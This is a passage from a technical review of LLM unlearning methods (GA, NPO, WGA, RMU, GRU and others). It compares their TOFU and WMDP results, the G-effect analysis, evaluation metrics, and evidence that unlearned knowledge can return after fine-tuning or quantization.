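| Before unlearning | 0.8039 | 0.7735 | 0.8307 | 0.8277 |
| GA | 0.1333 | 0.7033 | 0.4916 | 0.7780 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0293 | 0.3385 | 0.0980 | 0.7432 |
| KL | 0.0515 | 0.0953 | 0.2791 | 0.7207 |
| PO | 0.2387 | 0.5496 | 0.7397 | 0.7715 |
| NPO | 0.2543 | 0.1104 | 0.3700 | 0.7207 |
| RMU | 0.5093 | 0.4034 | 0.7526 | 0.7112 |

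In the 5% task, GA at first appeared to remove the targeted knowledge perfectly, but mixing in enough of the original model to restore the non-targeted knowledge also brought back almost all of the targeted knowledge. KL and NPO removed most of the targeted answers while damaging much less of the non-targeted knowledge.

The order does not hold on the other tasks. Gradient difference comes first at 1% and 10% but third at 5%, while NPO comes fifth at 1%, second at 5% and third at 10%. On Llama-2-7B, one of the two older methods with a retention term, gradient difference or KL, comes first every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers dismissed the GA family too soon. On Phi-1.5, NPO comes first at 1% and plain GA comes first at 5% and 10%. Wang's group suspects that GA's lead there reflects overfitting, because GA barely lowered the scores on paraphrased answers.

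Retention is only roughly equal across the methods. In the 5% task it ranges from 0.7112 to 0.7780, and four of the six methods fall below 0.745, the minimum the rule was meant to guarantee, possibly because the published search procedure returns the last α it tried, whether or not that value passed. These differences look too small to explain the large gap between GA and KL, but they matter in other comparisons. Wang and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which softens the model's predicted probabilities during unlearning, partly because it cut KL's score in the 10% task from 0.2791 to 0.0730. Retention also fell, from 0.7765 to 0.6851, so some of the improvement may reflect the usual trade-off between unlearning and retention.

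The ranking also depends on the choice of floor. Wang and colleagues write that the ranking in the 5% task stays the same when they change the floor, but it changes in their own figures. On Llama-2-7B, GA ranks third and NPO fourth with a floor of 40% or 60% of the original retention, while GA ranks last and NPO second with a floor of 90%.

Tuning affects the scores at least as much as the choice of method does. Gradient difference, KL and NPO each have a weight that sets how much retention counts during training, and Wang and colleagues chose one value per method for all the tasks. In the 5% task, raising KL's weight from 7 to 10 changed its score from 0.5423 to 0.0953. Gradient difference would have scored slightly better than KL with a weight of 4 instead of 2, and NPO would have beaten both with a weight of 50 instead of 20. Two of the tuning tables also include NPO with identical settings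 but give different scores for the 5% task, 0.4966 and 0.6062, without explanation. The gap of about 0.015 between KL and NPO therefore means very little.

### Low scores and lost knowledge

A low score may not mean that a model has forgotten something. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later showed that scores based on text overlap can be misleading. When asked who wrote the Harry Potter books, a model that gives the right name in a new sentence can score lower than one that repeats the expected sentence with the wrong name. The paper does not criticise extraction strength, but that metric has a similar weakness, because a model that produces the right name and then always ends the sentence differently scores 0.

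Their alternative uses only the probabilities of the words that state the fact, and compares their distribution in the unlearned model with that in the public model from which the developer started. Because the developer's fine-tuning also changes how a model handles text it has never seen, Miao and colleagues estimate that effect on separate data and correct for it. The method does not need a retrained model, which a developer who wanted unlearning would not have. It does depend somewhat on another language model to pick out the important words, which that model did correctly for 96 to 97% of the answers they checked by hand.

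Multiple-choice tests, which are common for hazardous knowledge, don't show how a model answers in its own words. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared 12 methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and other hazards. After unlearning, the NPO model got 28% right and the RMU model 27%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers then asked open questions and measured the share of responses that implied the correct answer. This entailment score, which they abbreviate as "ES", is unrelated to extraction strength. The original model scored 0.70, the RMU model 0.16 and the NPO model 0.02.

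In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the NPO model repeats a meaningless string, even though its scores seem clearly the best. NPO also did worse than RMU on open tests of general ability. A very low score can thus come from a model that can no longer write a sensible answer, and UWC's narrow measure of retention might not reveal that.

Less memory of the targeted data is not always better. In the benchmark by Dorna and colleagues, a model that was not trained on the data scored 0.31 on a scale where higher means less memory of them, while a model unlearned with gradient difference scored 0.97. The second model had become abnormally bad at the targeted answers, which can reveal to an outsider which data the developer tried to delete. Gradient difference ranked first of eight methods when privacy was left out of the ranking and last when it was included. UWC does not penalize a method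 for going past the level of a model that was never trained on the data.

Other researchers examine the model's internals. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of the loss to each parameter on targeted text, related text that the model should keep, and general text. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU changed this sensitivity by 7.05% for the hazardous material, 6.04% for related material and 0.24% for general text. A method that barely affects general text may therefore disturb related knowledge almost as much as its target. Across 12 methods, models that behaved similarly had often undergone very different internal changes.

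Ataee and Triantafillou caution that a large change inside a model does not prove that it has unlearned something. They also distinguish undoing the influence of particular examples from removing a broad concept or ability, and place TOFU closer to the first. UWC's results may therefore provide little evidence about removing, for instance, a model's knowledge of virology.

Unlearned knowledge often comes back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested six unlearning methods on the model Yi-6B. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered the model's accuracy on the targeted data from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One round of fine-tuning on those data brought accuracy back to about 77%.

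This fine-tuning may simply have taught the model the material again. Comparing it with a model never trained on that material would help test this, but accuracy figures like these do not include that comparison. Xu and colleagues also found recovery, though it was slower, after fine-tuning on other data, including unrelated text, which is much harder to explain as reteaching. Quantization, which rounds a model's parameters, provides similar evidence because it adds no information about the targeted data. On a test involving copyrighted books, Fan and colleagues found that NPO's score for recalling the targeted content rose from 2.10 to 30.30 when they stored the model in 4 bits. The same treatment made no difference to NPO on WMDP.

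Even a complete collapse in a model's accuracy can be reversible. When Xu and colleagues made a series of unlearning requests, GA at moderate settings sharply reduced accuracy on both targeted and non-targeted data, and relearning restored both. GA's scores of zero on TOFU before mixing therefore don't prove that it erased the knowledge. Xu and colleagues report one case in which the targeted knowledge stayed lost and the rest survived, but they call it only "seemingly irreversible" because another way of recovering the knowledge might still work.

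## How to choose a training objective for unlearning

Unlearning by further training requires an objective, the quantity that the training tries to lower. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a general form that covers most such methods:

objective = λ₁ · (removal loss on targeted data) + λ₂ · (ordinary loss on retained data) + λ₃ · (distance from the original model).

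The retained data are a sample of the non-targeted data. A method can omit either of the last two terms. The methods differ mostly in the removal loss, and a badly chosen removal loss can ruin the whole model.

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (ICLR 2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the gradients of the main removal losses and then designed new losses. The paper is joint work by the TMLR Group and Cornell University.

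### The G-effect

Let R(D; θ) be the risk, here the average loss of a model with parameters θ on data D, so a higher risk means worse performance. Let L be the unlearning objective. The G-effect at training step t is the dot product of their gradients:

e = ∇R(D; θ_t) · ∇L(θ_t).

A gradient step moves the parameters against ∇L, so it changes the risk by about −(learning rate) × e. If e is negative, the step makes the model worse on D. A good objective therefore has a G-effect that is clearly negative on targeted data and zero or positive on everything else.

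Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its risk has gradient (3, 1) on targeted data and (1, 2) on non-targeted data. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the targeted risk, so its objective has gradient (−3, −1). The G-effects are −10 on targeted data and −5 on non-targeted data, so the step worsens performance on both. An objective with gradient (−2, 1) would give G-effects of −5 and 0. It would remove targeted knowledge half as fast but, to a first approximation, leave performance on non-targeted data unchanged. Such a direction exists unless the two risk gradients point exactly the same way, but Wang and colleagues found that none of the existing removal losses consistently followed one.

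The G-effect is a first-order approximation that uses the slope of the risk and ignores its curvature, so it is accurate only for small parameter changes. The full derivation for a training run also contains a matrix of second derivatives, which Wang and colleagues replace with a single number. They recompute the G-effect at every step because gradients taken at the start would soon be out of date. They acknowledge that leaving out the matrix may hide important differences between objectives, and that loss is an imperfect measure of a model's knowledge.

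### Gradient ascent and weighted gradient ascent

Like SIGUA, GA reverses ordinary training. On a language model, it minimises the average log-probability of the targeted text. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the objective is never satisfied. For a single token with probability p, the gradient is

∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p.

A token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100. The training therefore gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten.

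Wang and colleagues tracked this over about 60 steps of unlearning on Llama-2-7B, using the 5% task from TOFU. The G-effect on targeted data fell to about −350,000, and the G-effect on non-targeted data fell on a similar scale. By about step 30, the factor 1/p had passed 10^17. The damage was worst between steps 20 and 40, and it affected the early layers most. Before step 20, removal could still outweigh the damage.

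The factor 1/p exaggerates the difference in how hard GA pushes the two tokens, because ∇p shrinks as p falls. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of log p with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p, which is 0.5 for the first token and 0.99 for the second, which is already forgotten. GA therefore pushes the second token's score about twice as hard as the first's, rather than 50 times as hard. This is still a serious fault, because the push should fade once a token is forgotten, but under GA it approaches its maximum.

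Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes the push fade. It multiplies each token's term by a power of the token's own probability:

L_WGA = average over targeted texts of Σ p_i^α · log p_i.

With the weight p^α held constant while computing the gradient, the factor in front of ∇p becomes

p^α · (1/p) = p^(α−1).

At α = 0, weighted gradient ascent is the same as gradient ascent. At α = 5, a token with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 0.0625 and one with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 0.00000001, so tokens the model has already forgotten have almost no effect on the update. Wang and colleagues describe this effect as a kind of early stopping.

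The weight must be held constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training would minimize p^5 · log p, which would pull each token's probability p towards e^(−1/5), or about 0.82, and the model would still retain much of what it was meant to unlearn.

### Negative preference optimization, by answer and by token

Negative preference optimization (NPO) comes from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps only the rejected half. If p is the model's probability for a whole targeted answer and p₀ is the original model's, the loss is

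L_NPO = average over targeted answers of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

Its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight for each answer:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

The weight starts at 1, when p equals p₀, and approaches 0 as the answer becomes less likely. At β = 0.5, an answer that has become 100 times less likely has a weight of 0.18.

Wang and colleagues found that this weighting not only stops training early but also tends to favour answers that the model can unlearn with little harm to non-targeted data. But those answers also tend to contribute less to removal, and some answers that are harmful to unlearn still get weights of about 0.5.

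Token-wise NPO (TNPO) applies NPO's weight formula to each token separately. Suppose an answer has become 100 times less likely only because the model has forgotten one name in it. NPO gives every token in the answer a weight of 0.18. TNPO, at β = 4, gives the name a weight near 0 and leaves the other tokens at 1, so training concentrates on what the model still remembers. But the weights don't reliably pick out the important words. In an answer about an invented "Irwin Literary Prize", some tokens in the prize's name got low weights, while the word "his" got a fairly high one.

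### Other removal losses and the retention terms

According to its G-effect, preference optimization (PO) removes the old answer only in the early steps, and later training may even help the model relearn it. PO does not directly lower the old answer's probability, so the model can learn to say it doesn't know without losing the fact.

RMU pushes the model's internal representation of targeted text towards a random vector. Its G-effects on targeted and non-targeted data are similar in size, as they are for GA, so it harms performance on other data about as much as it removes the targeted knowledge. The result also depends heavily on the layer chosen and the length of the random vector. With the wrong settings, RMU can work against removal.

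The retention terms from gradient difference and KL are meant to offset this damage. When Wang and colleagues combined each term with NPO, both helped retention, but the gradient difference term had the weaker G-effect, so they recommend KL. However, KL can only counteract the removal loss, which remains as harmful as before.

### Results on TOFU

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, with the KL term added to every method. The first two numeric columns show extraction strength.

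| Method | Non-targeted | Targeted | Model utility | Forget quality (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.8277 | 0.7735 | 0.6345 | −32.13 |
| GA | 0.0300 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −12.42 |
| PO | 0.5572 | 0.8437 | 0.6466 | −28.85 |
| RMU | 0.1262 | 0.0000 | 0.5801 | −21.44 |
| NPO | 0.1747 | 0.0764 | 0.5285 | −9.96 |
| WGA | 0.4709 | 0.0053 | 0.6438 | −16.33 |
| TNPO | 0.5017 | 0.0160 | 0.6348 | −32.13 |

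The last two columns are TOFU's own measures. Model utility combines several tests of what the model should still know. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical comparison with a model that never trained on the targeted data, so its logarithm is 0 at best. (The main text of the paper swaps these two definitions.)

WGA and TNPO removed nearly all of the targeted answers, but on non-targeted data WGA kept only 57% of the original extraction strength and TNPO only 61%. Some of that loss was in exact wording, since WGA kept 75% on paraphrased answers. WGA also did not reduce model utility. The loss is still large for methods that are supposed to leave other knowledge intact.

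NPO looks much worse here than in the group's UWC comparison, where it retained nearly three times as much before mixing, on the same model and task. This is probably because the UWC comparison gave NPO's retention term a weight of 20, while here the term had no extra weight. With that weight, NPO retains about as much as the new methods, and they outperform it mainly on removal.

WGA also did well when Wang and colleagues used UWC to tune the methods. At α = 5, its mixed model scored 0.7533 on non-targeted data and only 0.0103 on targeted data, while NPO scored 0.4966 on targeted data. But WGA still scored 0.3516 on paraphrases of the targeted answers, compared with 0.4126 before unlearning, so what it had removed was mainly the exact wording. Raising α to 7 reduced the paraphrase score to 0.1430.

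The G-effect was a poor guide to choosing α. Wang and colleagues prefer small values because they make the G-effect on targeted data more negative. But at α = 0.1, the mixed model still scored 0.5681 on the targeted answers, and the main experiments used values of 5 and 7.

NPO has the better forget quality in this task. TNPO's score is the same as before any unlearning, even though the model can hardly reproduce a targeted answer. TNPO has probably suppressed the answers below the level of a never-trained model, as gradient difference did in the privacy ranking. Wang and colleagues prefer their own methods because they retain more of the model's other knowledge. Going too far may do little harm when the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, but for a request to delete personal data, NPO's closer match to a never-trained model is an advantage.

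The group recommends WGA as the default because it generally performs well and has only one setting to tune. On the 10% task, the model trained with WGA scored 0.6642 on non-targeted data, where higher is better, and 0.0287 on targeted data, where lower is better.

### Later methods

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, made the retention condition part of the training itself. This is the group's own work, published at ICML in 2025. Let g be the gradient of any unlearning objective and r the gradient of the loss on retained data. When g · r is negative, GRU replaces g with

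g′ = g − (g · r / ‖r‖²) · r,

which removes the part of the update that would harm retention. In the two-parameter example, g is (−3, −1) and r is (1, 2), so g · r is −5 and ‖r‖² is 5. The corrected gradient is (−2, 1), the harmless direction found earlier. In practice, GRU estimates r from small batches, so it protects only the kind of knowledge that the retained data represent.

On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, GRU raised the logarithm of GA's forget quality from −16.93 to −3.52. Plain GA used no retained data, so the comparison favors GRU, but the researchers also report gains for gradient difference, which does use retained data. No single objective was best in every setting. The researchers suggest NPO-based methods as the default, whereas the ICLR paper suggested WGA.

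WGA depends heavily on its retention term. In their tests without retained data, its model utility fell from 0.63 to 0.44 on the 5% task and to 0.12 on the 10% task, while NPO's was 0.49 and 0.29.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses models that rephrase an answer they were trained to unlearn. Its first and corresponding authors are at the University of Macau, and Han and two other members of the TMLR Group are co-authors. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely, and much of the gain goes to answers that mean the same thing. An NPO model that had to unlearn that an invented author writes "in English to reach a global audience" replied, "She mainly writes in English." This reply still revealed the fact, although its overlap score was only 0.20.

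Their remedy is to also unlearn the model's own confident alternatives. One version lowers the probability of other likely tokens at each position, and a stronger version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the data to be unlearned. With Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% task, the stronger version scored 0.64 on a combined measure of removal and utility. NPO scored 0.63, already close to the 0.65 of a model retrained without the data, which left little room for improvement. On the 5% task, the stronger version beat NPO by more, 0.60 to 0.53.

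*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies what the model should say after unlearning. The method trains a model to reason about whether a question falls within the forbidden subject and then to refuse with an explanation, and it combines this with gradient difference. The paper is not the group's work, as neither Han nor the university appears in the author list, but it is not fully independent because Qizhou Wang, the first author of the ICLR paper, is a co-author from RIKEN.

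On the biology questions in WMDP, a judge model gave the method an average of 7.01 out of 10 for unlearning quality, compared with 0.21 for WGA. But two of the three ratings in that average reward refusals and helpful replies, which WGA doesn't train a model to produce. The method still scored 5.50 without the gradient difference part, so learning to refuse accounts for much of its score.

### WGA in other researchers' tests

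WGA's results vary across tests outside the original paper. In the joint study with Macau, WGA scored 0.52 on the combined measure for Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% task, well below NPO's 0.63. The two methods had the same utility, so WGA's weakness was in removal. The removal score includes the probability of paraphrased answers, and WGA had also done poorly on that measure in the UWC tuning.

The results on WMDP are hard to reconcile. Li and colleagues found that WGA reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 27%, close to guessing, and accuracy on a general knowledge test from 58% to 48%. NPO had the same effect on biology but reduced general knowledge accuracy to 44%. Liao and colleagues used the same base model, and their judge rated WGA's answers to general questions at almost 0 out of 10. Different training settings could explain this, or WGA may have left a model that can pick an option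 but can't write a sensible answer. The judge's ratings are also questionable, since RMU's general answers averaged 6.5 and the original model's only 4.2.

The most favourable evidence comes from a fully independent study. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It measured whether answers still contained the right names and other entities, and scored removal and retention on scales where 1 is best. On the 10% task, WGA scored 0.978 for removal and 0.984 for retention, compared with 0.872 and 0.604 for NPO. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) introduced a later token-weighting method, which scored 0.919 and 0.991. This method gives most weight to tokens with a moderate loss, much as SIGUA did with images.

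A summary table in the same paper marks WGA as failing on retention, which contradicts the score of 0.984. The table may describe a smaller model, since Tiwary and colleagues say smaller models tend to forget too much. On news articles from MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, WGA tied for the best retention at 0.706 but scored 0.570 for removal, about average for the eleven methods.

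WGA did badly on privacy. On the 10% TOFU task, it scored 0.482 for hiding which data the developer had removed, the third lowest of the eleven scores.

The benchmark by Dorna and colleagues does not include WGA. It ranked SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, first of eight methods. In the joint study with Macau, which used the same software, SimNPO scored only 0.29 on the 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest of any method tested on that task. Dorna and colleagues took privacy into account and the joint study did not, which may explain part of the difference.
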